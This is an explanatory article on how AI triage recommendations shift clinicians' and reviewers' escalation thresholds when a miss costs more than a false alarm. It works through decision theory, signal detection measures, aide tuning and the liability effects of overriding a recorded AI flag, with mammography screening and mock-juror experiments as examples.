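# How AI triage recommendations change what people escalate when misses cost more than false alarms

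## What is an escalation threshold, and how could an AI recommendation move it?

A triage aide is software that sorts cases into those a person should look into further and those they can probably leave alone, but the person still decides. Such aides mark suspicious patches on medical images, flag bags at airport security and monitor hospital patients' vital signs.

In breast screening, for example, a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, from a woman with no symptoms. The radiologist can leave her until her next routine screen or recall her for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. Suppose software has already analysed the image and marked a small patch that looks to the radiologist like ordinary dense tissue. Some radiologists would recall her because of the mark, although they would not have done so without it.

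*Escalation* means sending a case on for further attention. A radiologist escalates by recalling a woman, a triage nurse by raising a patient's urgency level, and a junior analyst by passing an item to a senior one. The software either marks a case (a *flag*) or leaves it unmarked (a *clear*). The radiologist can err by sending home a woman who has cancer (a *miss*) or by recalling a woman who has none (a *false alarm*). Most people would say a miss is much worse, since the cancer may grow until the next screen, while a needless recall causes some worry and takes some clinic time. The *cost ratio* expresses how much worse as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm.

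*National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) reports counts for this decision from 458,175 American screening examinations between 2011 and 2018. All of them used tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that builds a layered picture of the breast.

| | Recalled | Not recalled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 2,638 | 380 (misses) | 3,018 |
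| No cancer | 35,565 (false alarms) | 419,592 | 455,157 |
| Total | 38,203 | 419,972 | 458,175 |

"Cancer" here means a diagnosis within twelve months of the examination, so the 380 misses may include tumours that nobody could have seen at the time.

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real problems, here 3,018 out of 458,175, or about 0.66%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the radiologists escalated, 87.4%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that they left alone, 92.2%. Both describe the decision given whether the woman has cancer, while the two *predictive values* describe how likely she is to have or not have cancer given the decision. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the probability that a recalled woman has cancer, 6.9%, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the probability that a woman who was not recalled is free of it, 99.9%.

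The PPV is only 6.9%, even though the readers catch seven cancers in eight, mostly because the base rate of cancer is low. There were 455,157 healthy examinations and 2,638 cancers, so even a false-alarm rate of 7.8% produces far more false alarms than detected cancers. If cancer were ten times as common and the radiologists kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be about 44%. All of these measures apply equally to the aide, with "flagged" and "cleared" in place of "recalled" and "not recalled".

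### The threshold that costs imply

It can make sense to recall a woman who very probably has no cancer, because the better action is the one with the lower expected cost. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the parallel case of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Let p be the probability that this woman has cancer, given everything the radiologist knows. A recall is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Sending her home is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_miss. Recall is the cheaper action whenever (1 − p) × C_FA is less than p × C_miss, and the two are equal at

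p* = C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

Dividing top and bottom by C_FA gives p* = 1 / (1 + cost ratio). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the radiologist should recall a woman when her chance of cancer is above 50%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and the radiologist should recall even a woman who has a 95% chance of being healthy.

In the formula, C_miss is how much worse it is to send a woman with cancer home than to recall her, and C_FA is how much worse it is to recall a healthy woman than to leave her alone. Medicine has had the same rule for decades in another notation. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the benefit of treatment to a patient who has the disease, and H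 is the harm to one who does not.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a person's threshold how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but refuse it at any lower risk. His threshold odds are 20 to 80, so he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers and colleagues guess that most men's thresholds lie between 10% and 40%. A man with a 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a man with a 40% threshold treats it as 1.5 times as bad.

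A person's *escalation threshold* is the probability above which that person actually escalates. It can differ from p*, the threshold that given costs of a miss and a false alarm would justify. Djulbegovic and colleagues say that clinicians have rarely used the Pauker and Kassirer model because its thresholds have seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

### Seeing better or escalating more readily

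An observer can only infer a threshold from the radiologist's decisions, and those are ambiguous. Suppose radiologists find more cancers after their clinic installs an AI tool. The tool may be helping them tell cancers from harmless tissue, or they may just be recalling more women, which would have found some of the extra cancers even without the tool.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is not enough to settle this. The radiologists in the table were right about 92% of the time, but a radiologist who recalled nobody would have been right 99.3% of the time while missing every cancer.

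Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates the two explanations. Each mammogram leaves the radiologist with some strength of suspicion. Cancers produce stronger suspicion on average, but the strength varies from case to case, so there are two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless images and one for cancers. Somewhere along the scale the radiologist has a cut-off and recalls every woman whose image exceeds it. The distance between the peaks of the two curves is *discrimination*, written d′. The position of the cut-off is the *criterion*, written c. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

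d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus specificity. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of case apart. A c of 0 puts the cut-off where the two curves cross. The person escalates on weaker evidence than that if c is negative, and requires stronger evidence if c is positive.

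*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example that applies easily to escalation. Two people each judge a set of items, half of which are real signals. The first has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and is right 84% of the time. The second has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and is right 74% of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, so the first is no better at telling signals from noise, despite being right more often. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and about −1 for the second. If a miss were bad enough, the second person would be the better hire, because they miss 2% of signals while the first misses 16%.

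Hit rates alone mislead in the same way, and so does subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, drew attention to radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. Their colleagues found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that different cut-offs caused part of the disagreement. Radiologists were then instructed to read all the images with a low cut-off first, then re-read the suspicious ones with a high cut-off.

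For the screening table, the formulas give a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of about +0.14. The value of c can be positive even when a missed cancer is considered worse than a needless recall, because c describes how much evidence the image must supply, while p* is a probability that already takes the base rate into account. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds are about 151 to 1 against cancer. An image at the cut-off is about 1.4 times as likely to come from a woman with cancer as from one without (e^(c × d′)). A woman whose image is at the cut-off therefore has odds of cancer of roughly 1.4 to 151, a probability just under 1%. A threshold of that size fits a cost ratio of about 100.

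This arithmetic is rough because it treats many radiologists with different cut-offs as one. Still, it shows why a PPV is a bad guide to a threshold. The average recalled woman had a 6.9% chance of cancer, but the woman whose recall was most doubtful had a much lower chance. It also shows that c has to change when the base rate changes, even if the costs and p* stay the same.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the cut-off only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and equal width is the more doubtful condition. If one curve is wider, d′ will change when a person merely escalates more readily. Researchers cannot detect this problem from yes-or-no decisions alone. They need people to rate how suspicious each case is, which amounts to observing several cut-offs at once.

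The same two measures also suit decisions that people make with AI help. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) note that researchers usually evaluate such systems by accuracy or by how often people agree with the AI. People can start demanding more or less evidence without changing either number, and Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias".

### Two ways an aide can make a miss costlier

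The phrase "an aide that treats misses as costlier" can mean two things, and they work through different parts of the calculation.

The first is a matter of tuning the aide, which estimates how likely a case is to be a real problem and flags the case if the estimate exceeds an alerting threshold. The designers, the hospital or sometimes the user can set this threshold, and people who fear misses set it low. The aide then flags many harmless cases, so any one flag is weak evidence of cancer, while a clear becomes more reassuring. The radiologist weighs the flag or clear together with what the image shows, which changes p, the radiologist's estimate for this woman. The consequences of a miss for the woman and the radiologist don't change, and neither does the threshold p*.

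The second is a matter of records. Suppose the software's mark goes on file, the radiologist sends the woman home anyway, and she turns out to have cancer. A review panel or a lawyer can now find the mark and ask why the radiologist overrode it. The harm to the woman is the same as before, but the miss costs the radiologist more than a miss on an unmarked image would have. If the radiologist's own cost ratio doubles from 20 to 40 on marked images, p* for those images drops from 4.8% to 2.4%, although the evidence has not changed at all. (Disagreeing may also cost something when the radiologist is right, for instance if the clinic wants a written reason for every override.)

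An aide can have either property without the other. A hospital might tune its software to flag freely and keep no record of the flags, or tune it evenly and store every one. Either property makes a radiologist more likely to recall a woman whose image is flagged, so a rise in those recalls doesn't show which property caused it. Recalls among women with unflagged images are more informative, because a generously tuned aide gives the radiologist a good reason to recall fewer of them, while recording the flags does not. Total recalls could therefore fall with a generously tuned aide.

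An AI tool can also change escalation in ways that have little to do with how serious a miss would be. Its marks direct attention, so a radiologist may look closely at the marked area and less closely at the rest of the breast. As radiologists gain experience with the tool, their trust in it grows or shrinks, which changes how much weight they give a flag. If the software also selects which images reach the radiologist, it changes the mix of cases and therefore the base rate. Checking flags also adds to the workload, which may make radiologists less careful with everything else.

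*Compliance* is acting on a flag as if it were true, such as recalling a woman because the software marked her image. *Reliance* is taking the absence of a flag to mean that nothing is wrong, for example by passing quickly over an unmarked image. The two responses need separate names because an aid may strengthen one and weaken the other, though many writers use "reliance" for any agreement with an AI. Neither is a mistake in itself, since a radiologist who goes along with a good aid will usually be right to do so.

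*Automation bias* refers to mistakes people make because they rely on an aid's output, or lack of output, despite contrary evidence. For example, a radiologist might dismiss a suspicious lump because the software has not marked it. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, warn that authors define the term differently. Some include a cause, such as complacency or excessive trust, in the definition and so risk overlooking other causes.

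*Alert fatigue* is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many that proved unimportant. It can defeat the purpose of cautious tuning. Gadala and colleagues use the example of a smoke alarm whose makers set it to detect the faintest smoke to save lives. It goes off so often over nothing that the household may learn to ignore it, which could put them at greater risk than a less sensitive alarm would.

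## How should a careful reviewer respond to an aide tuned to avoid misses?

We need a standard for the right response to judge whether a person responds too strongly or too weakly to flags, and decision theory supplies one. A reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost keeps p* fixed, combines the flag or clear with the evidence in the case, and escalates if the resulting probability of a real problem is above p*.

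Suppose that 2% of cases are real problems and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so p* is 4.8%. Aide A has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Aide B, which its designers tuned to avoid misses, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. In 10,000 cases, 200 of them real problems, the aides would produce these results:

| | Aide A | Aide B |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems flagged | 160 | 190 |
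| Harmless cases flagged | 490 | 2,940 |
| Real problems cleared | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless cases cleared | 9,310 | 6,860 |
| Risk after a flag (PPV) | 24.6% | 6.1% |
| Risk after a clear (1 − NPV) | 0.43% | 0.15% |

B misses 30 fewer problems than A and raises 2,450 more false flags. It flags almost a third of all cases, so its flag only triples the risk, from 2% to 6.1%, while A's flag multiplies it by twelve. B's clear, on the other hand, leaves about a third of the risk that A's clear leaves. (B is not exactly A with a lower alerting threshold. Its d′ is about 2.2 and A's is about 2.5, so A retuned to a sensitivity of 95% would keep a specificity of 80%.)

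*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors commonly have low PPVs.

A reviewer who has no evidence except the aide's output should escalate flagged cases if the PPV is above p*, and cleared cases if 1 − NPV is above p*. This rule follows from an inequality in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, in which Botzer, Meyer and colleagues compare the expected value of acting on a cue with that of ignoring it. For both aides here, the reviewer should escalate flagged cases but not cleared ones. B's PPV is only slightly above p*, though. If only 1% of cases were real problems, it would be 3.1%, and B's flag alone would no longer justify escalation.

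### How much evidence the reviewer should demand

Most reviewers can also look at the case. The strength of what they see is a *likelihood ratio*: how many times more often such an appearance occurs among real problems than among harmless cases. A ratio of 1 is uninformative, and a ratio below 1 is reassuring. Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplication if it works with odds:

odds of a real problem = base-rate odds × aide's likelihood ratio × reviewer's likelihood ratio

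The base-rate odds are 1 to 49, and the odds at p* are 1 to 20, so without an aide the reviewer's own evidence must have a likelihood ratio above 49/20, or 2.45. A's flag is 16 times as common among real problems as among harmless cases (80% against 5%), so it lowers the required ratio to 2.45/16, or 0.15. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Likelihood ratio needed to escalate | Aide A | Aide B |
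|---|---|---|
| No aide | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| After a flag | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| After a clear | 11.6 | 34 |

After A's flag, the reviewer should escalate unless the case looks more than six times as typical of a harmless case as of a real problem. After B's flag, even mildly reassuring evidence is enough reason not to escalate. But a clear from B is more reassuring than a clear from A. If an image looks 20 times as typical of a real problem as of a harmless case, the risk is still 7.9% after A clears it, so the reviewer should escalate, but only 2.8% after B clears it, so the reviewer should not.

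This is the *contingent criterion model*, which Robinson and Sorkin published in 1985. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe it as a sequence. The aide gives its judgment first, and the person then sets a criterion that depends on that judgment, readier to escalate after a flag and more demanding after a clear. (In experiments people generally move in the right direction, but less far than the model prescribes.)

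*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives the version with unequal costs, which the table uses. It also points out that the ratio between the two criteria depends only on the aide. With aide A, a reviewer needs 76 times as much evidence to escalate after a clear as after a flag, and with aide B, 44 times as much. If the cost ratio doubled to 40, every requirement in the table would halve and those multiples would stay the same. The model assumes that the costs of a miss and a false alarm don't depend on whether the aide flagged the case.

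Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler state in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* that compliance should depend on the PPV, not the NPV, and reliance on the NPV, not the PPV. They measure compliance as the drop in the criterion c from unaided cases to flagged ones, and reliance as the rise in c from unaided cases to cleared ones. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, ideal compliance is 1.39 with A and 0.58 with B, and ideal reliance is 0.78 with A and 1.32 with B.

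Someone who moves from A to B should therefore comply less and rely more. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, describe the same two changes as the usual result of lowering an alert's threshold. A fall in compliance after such a change could be due to alert fatigue, but compliance would also fall if the reviewer were perfectly attentive.

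### Whether total escalations rise or fall

B's frequent, weak flags and its rarer, stronger clears pull the total in different directions, and the outcome depends partly on how well the reviewer can judge cases alone. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, compare people with an ideal user of an aide, and their *Online Supplement 1* gives formulas for that user's hit and false-alarm rates. With a cost ratio of 20 put into the formulas, ideal reviewers would escalate these numbers out of 10,000 cases:

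| | No aide | Aide A | Aide B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reviewer (d′ = 1): escalated | 866 | 623 | 1,335 |
| of which real problems | 69 | 160 | 147 |
| Stronger reviewer (d′ = 2): escalated | 865 | 526 | 751 |
| of which real problems | 142 | 172 | 168 |

With B, the weaker reviewer should escalate about 50% more cases than without an aide, while the stronger reviewer should escalate fewer. The stronger reviewer can reject three-quarters of B's flags on sight and accept nearly all of its clearances. The weaker reviewer has too little evidence to reject so many flags. Escalations could therefore rise or fall after a hospital installs an aide tuned to avoid misses, even if reviewers use it ideally.

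Both reviewers find slightly more real problems with A than with B, although B itself misses far fewer. B's flags are such weak evidence that the reviewer is right not to escalate some flagged cases, even though some of those are real problems. B is also the worse detector. Retuning A to a sensitivity of 95% would raise the number of real problems the stronger reviewer catches to 175, but would produce about 160 more false alarms than A's original setting.

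To be more careful, a reviewer might escalate every case that either the aide flags or they find suspicious on their own, a rule Bartlett and McCarley include among the alternatives to the contingent criterion. With aide B, the stronger reviewer would then escalate about 3,640 cases and miss only three, but the total cost would be nearly double what the same reviewer incurs with no aide. More generally, Meyer and Kuchar point out that people who give a weak aide too much weight can do worse than they would alone.

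### When the person and the aide find the same cases hard

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the aide's output and the reviewer's evidence are independent given the truth. That is, among real problems, those the aide misses must look just as suspicious to the reviewer as those it flags, and a similar condition applies to harmless cases. This is unlikely to hold when software and a radiologist read the same image, since a faint tumour may be hard for both to see.

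Suppose 120 of the 200 real problems are conspicuous and 80 are subtle. Aide A flags all the conspicuous ones and half of the subtle ones, which gives its usual 160. Without help, the reviewer notices something in 90% of the conspicuous problems and 20% of the subtle ones, or 62% of all real problems, and in 10% of harmless cases.

A reviewer who assumes their misses are independent of A's expects to notice 62% of the 40 problems that A cleared and miss about 15. But all 40 are subtle, and the reviewer misses 32. When A has cleared a case and the reviewer also sees nothing, the true risk of a problem is 0.38%, but the reviewer would calculate 0.18% by assuming independence. A's clear alone had already lowered the risk to 0.43%, so the reviewer's own look adds almost no reassurance.

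The formula instead overstates the risk when the reviewer notices something in a cleared case. It gives 2.6% when the true risk is 0.85%, because A would have flagged the problems this reviewer is good at noticing. When A and the reviewer find the same cases difficult, their agreement to clear a case is therefore less reassuring than it seems, and a suspicion that only the reviewer has is less alarming.

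Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, gave a person and an automated alarm information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The more dependent the information, the worse the pair discriminated. In the more dependent conditions, which they consider closer to real life, the alarm did not always help more than it hurt.

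The possible gains are modest even when the person and the aide have independent evidence. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that if each has a d′ of 1, they can reach about 1.3 together, and that an aide with a d′ of 0.5 would raise the same person only to about 1.08. They think these figures are probably too high for practice because the person and the aide will often share information.

Their calculation also assumes that a flag doesn't change the reviewer's own ability. They cite an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which people seemed to discriminate differently when an alert was present, possibly because they looked more carefully. A reviewer who looks more carefully at flagged cases has better evidence about them than about cleared ones, so a single d′ can't describe both.

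### Why the best alarm setting changes when a person has the last word

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, found that the setting that gives an alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own does not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. Usual practice was to choose that setting. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two noisy detectors with partly correlated information. The alarm draws the operator's attention, and the operator then checks the data and decides, as happens on aircraft flight decks and in power-plant control rooms and automated factories.

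When misses are extremely harmful, an alarm acting alone has to raise many false alarms, because nobody will catch the problems it fails to flag. If a competent reviewer also checks the cases it clears, the reviewer will catch some of those problems. The alarm can then require stronger evidence before flagging a case, which makes each flag more informative to the reviewer.

In the running example, if an aide has A's discrimination and the cost ratio rises to 500, the aide would do best alone with a sensitivity of about 98.5% and a specificity of 62%. Paired with the stronger reviewer, it would do best at about 96% and 78%, and the pair's expected cost would be about 7% lower than if the aide kept its stand-alone setting.

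The adjustment is sometimes towards a more generous setting. When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the low base rate matters more than the harm of a miss, and the best stand-alone setting, with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 95%, is close to A's. With the stronger reviewer, the best setting is slightly more generous, at about 85% and 92%, but the change reduces the total harm from errors by only about 1%. B's setting is too generous in both cases. Even used alone, B would do better than A only if a miss were more than about 82 times as bad as a false alarm.

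These gains are small, and they assume a reviewer with unlimited attention. Sorkin and Woods wrote that designers can make large gains by setting the alarm with the operator's workload in mind. An ideal reviewer never does worse with an aide, because they can ignore a useless flag without effort, but an operator with other work has to stop and check. According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm may outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. But Wickens and Colcombe add that an operator who trusts that nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent can give more attention to other tasks, which may offset the extra interruptions.

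*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested the two-stage idea in a driving simulator. Ten drivers earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the gap was probably too small. The threshold that theory recommended for a warning system acting alone produced no misses but frequent false alarms, while the one it recommended for system and driver as a team produced some misses and no false alarms.

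Drivers did best with the team threshold. The stand-alone threshold was still better than no warnings, although four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored a warning and attempted a risky pass. The study was small, and its warnings were much more accurate than B's flags, but it shows that people can make safer decisions with an alarm that misses some dangers than with one that misses none.

### When following a clear is a mistake

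In every 10,000 cases, B clears ten real problems. Without an aide, the stronger reviewer would have escalated about seven of them. With B, the same reviewer should demand much stronger evidence before escalating a cleared case, and so will escalate about two. B's clears therefore cause about five misses, even when the reviewer does everything right.

Following a clear is not in itself an error, even when the clear turns out to be wrong. The policy that missed those five problems also avoided about 490 false alarms among the cases that B cleared. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the five misses are equivalent to only about 100 false alarms. A panel that investigated the five cases would find that the reviewer had some grounds for suspicion but passed each case after the software cleared it, and it might well call this automation bias.

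Accepting the aide's clear is an error if the reviewer's own evidence was strong enough to outweigh it. If an image is 50 times as likely to appear in a real problem as in a harmless case, the risk is still 6.8% after B clears it. That is well above p*, so the reviewer should escalate the case. To tell this mistake from bad luck, an investigator has to know how suspicious the case looked before anyone knew the outcome.

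A clear can also be weaker evidence in a particular case than it is on average. Suppose a patient's history puts the risk at 20% before anyone looks at the image. After A's clear the risk is still 5.0%, so the reviewer should escalate unless the image itself is reassuring. It would be a mistake to assume the usual 0.43% risk after a clear for this patient, or to rely on the aide's average sensitivity for a kind of problem it often misses.

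The opposite mistake is to overrule the aide without being able to tell reliably when it is wrong. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an aide that is right 70% of the time. The person accepts the aide's advice in half of all cases, chosen no better than at random, and has less time left for the others, so gets only 40% of those right. Overall accuracy falls to 55%, worse than either the person or the aide alone. If the person could accept 70% of the good advice and only 30% of the bad, accuracy would rise to about 66%, better than working alone but still worse than always following the aide.

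Finally, the reviewer may hardly examine cleared cases, and whether that is a mistake depends on how long each examination takes. For the stronger reviewer, examining a case that A has cleared reduces the expected cost by about 1/45 of a false alarm, compared with about 1/276 for a case that B has cleared. If a false alarm is as bad as losing an hour of the reviewer's time, it is worth spending up to 80 seconds on a case cleared by A and 13 seconds on one cleared by B. These figures assume the aide's sensitivity stays the same. Someone still has to examine a sample of cleared cases, because otherwise a fall in sensitivity, such as after a change of scanner, could go unnoticed for a long time.

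## What if the AI's flag makes it costlier to say no?

For an ideal reviewer, the only downside of rejecting a flag is the harm done if the case is a real problem. A working radiologist or judge who rejects one may also face an audit, a complaint or a lawsuit in which the flag is evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, worked out what happens if a recommendation changes the consequences a person faces for a decision as well as their beliefs about the case.

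In their model, a designer decides when the algorithm recommends each action, and a decision-maker with some private evidence makes the choice. The two actions are "safe" and "risky". For a judge, jailing a defendant is safe and releasing the defendant is risky. For a reviewer, escalating a case is safe and passing it is risky, so a "safe" recommendation flags the case and a "risky" one clears it.

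### How an extra loss moves the threshold

The designer and the reviewer both lose c_I from a needless escalation and c_II from a miss. The reviewer alone bears a further loss, Δ, after passing a flagged case that turns out to be a real problem. There is no extra loss if the case was harmless.

The threshold for flagged cases is therefore the usual p* with Δ added to the cost of a miss:

p_flag = c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ)

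If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 20, and missing a case the AI flagged costs an extra 20 (Δ), the escalation threshold for flagged cases is 1/41, or 2.4%. The threshold for cleared cases stays at 4.8%.

A flag from aide B, the generously tuned one, implies a 6.1% risk on its own. Without Δ, the reviewer should reject that flag if their own evidence has a likelihood ratio below 0.77. With a Δ of 20, the ratio has to be below 0.39, so the evidence must be at least 2.6 times as likely in a harmless case as in a real problem. If it is only twice as likely, the risk is 3.1%, and the reviewer escalates the case to protect themselves, even though not escalating would be better for the patient.

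Even a moderate Δ can reverse the aide's effect on total escalations. The stronger reviewer (d′ = 2) would ideally escalate 865 of 10,000 cases without an aide and 751 with B. With B and a Δ of 20, they would escalate about 1,080. The extra 329 or so cases include about 11 real problems. That is 28 false alarms for each extra problem found, although a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

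### What the model implies, and under what conditions

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, for any fixed way of making recommendations, a larger Δ never makes people less likely to follow a flag. As Δ grows without limit, the reviewer rejects a flag only when certain that the case is harmless. The distortion is generally small when the evidence nearly settles the case and large when any choice carries a substantial risk of error.

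The harm from errors, weighted by c_I and c_II, also never falls as Δ grows, because the reviewer stops acting on information the algorithm doesn't have. In some settings, even the best-designed recommendation is worse than no recommendation, which never happens with an ideal reviewer.

With aide B, though, the stronger reviewer would do better without the aide only if the penalty Δ were above about 135, nearly seven times the cost of the miss. The weaker reviewer (d′ = 1) would do better with B however large the penalty, since escalating every case B flags is still better than relying on their own poor judgment. So the damage depends on how good the lost private knowledge was. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges, found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance, while the other 10% did better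 than it. A penalty for overrides would discourage many bad overrides by these judges, along with the good ones.

The proof that Δ only does harm also assumes that the designer and the reviewer weigh errors alike before Δ is added. If a reviewer treats a miss as only 10 times as bad as a false alarm but the right ratio is 20, a Δ of 10 lowers their threshold for flagged cases to the correct 4.8%. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that the extra loss may improve decisions in such cases.

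McLaughlin and Spiess also show that if rejecting one recommendation becomes costlier, the algorithm should give that recommendation less often. This result needs more assumptions. The person's evidence and the algorithm's must be independent given what both can see, and each must reduce to a single score that rises with the risk. The evidence must also vary smoothly, and there must be one clearly best alerting threshold. Even then, the proof covers only small values of Δ, and they mention pathological cases in which the best adjustment goes the other way. A hospital that fears misses has a reason to tune its software to flag generously, but if it also stores every flag where a lawyer could later find it, it has a competing reason to flag less.

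Another remedy is to let the algorithm answer "don't know" in uncertain cases, so there is no recommendation to go against. If that answer carries no extra loss, some rule for when to give it will do at least as well as either the person or the algorithm alone. If the person normally sees a numerical risk score, hiding the middling scores removes information, which could only hurt a reviewer with no Δ but may help one who has it.

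### Where the extra loss might come from

McLaughlin and Spiess also derive Δ from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more than an equal gain, so it can arise without legal liability. If the flag sets the reviewer's reference point, and losses relative to that point count λ times as much as gains, then Δ = (λ − 1) × c_II. A λ of 2 gives the Δ of 20 used above. Loss aversion also increases the cost of needlessly escalating a cleared case, so the escalation threshold after a clear rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

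Institutions are likely to be less even-handed. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may get a complaint from an insurer but is unlikely to be sued for malpractice. If a judge jails a defendant who would have behaved well, the mistake never comes to light, because nobody sees what the defendant would have done if released. These false alarms still harm the patient and the defendant. Institutions therefore tend to put too much blame on misses relative to false alarms, and having the AI's flag on file adds to the imbalance.

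Saying no may also be a burden whatever the outcome, for instance if the clinic requires a written reason. If each rejection adds a burden d, McLaughlin and Spiess give the escalation threshold as (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II). With d equal to half a false alarm, the threshold is 2.4%, practically the same as with a Δ of 20. A burden so much smaller than the blame can have the same effect because the reviewer must write a reason for every rejection but is blamed only for the few rejected flags that were right. If writing the reason is as burdensome as a false alarm, the reviewer will escalate every flagged case, including those they know to be harmless.

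### Whom mock jurors blame

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the legal part of this premise in a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment, which AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports. In the experiment, 652 people considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 considered one over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly gave each person one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many answered no, siding with the patient.

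| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the case | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also found nothing, and 1% of its clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |

Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had rejected an AI flag. In the bleed case, the share who did so was almost 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI (p = 0.01). Telling participants that half of the flags were false removed all of this increase in the bleed case, but less than half of it in the cancer case. Most triage aids that look for rare problems produce a much higher share of false flags (94% of B's are false), and the experiment didn't test a rate that high.

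These percentages give a rough estimate of Δ if we assume that the cost of a miss to the radiologist is proportional to the chance of losing in court. In the bleed case, the flag raises that chance by 29%, so a cost ratio of 20 becomes about 26 and the threshold falls from 4.8% to roughly 3.7%. In the cancer case, the flag raises the chance by 21%, so the ratio becomes about 24 and the threshold falls to roughly 4.0%. These drops are meaningful but much smaller than the halving in the example. Δ could be larger if a flag on record also makes patients more likely to sue or hospitals more likely to settle.

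As Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the participants were members of the public, not radiologists, so the experiment shows that the blame exists but not that it changes radiologists' recall decisions. No version of the experiment involved a needless recall. However, *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images.

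The size of the penalty also depends on how the radiologist works. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's flag of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result available, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The flag and the injury were the same in both versions, so software that flags equally often could shift thresholds by very different amounts in two hospitals with different workflows. Both experiments used invented cases because most real malpractice claims settle out of public view or take years to litigate, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026).

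### When a clear gives cover

When the software clears a case, it could have the opposite effect. A radiologist who misses a cancer can point out that the software missed it too. If that halves the blame, so that a miss is 10 times as bad for the radiologist as a false alarm instead of 20 times, their threshold for recalling women the software cleared rises to 9.1%. A missed cancer is still just as harmful to the patient, so the radiologist now passes some women who should have been recalled.

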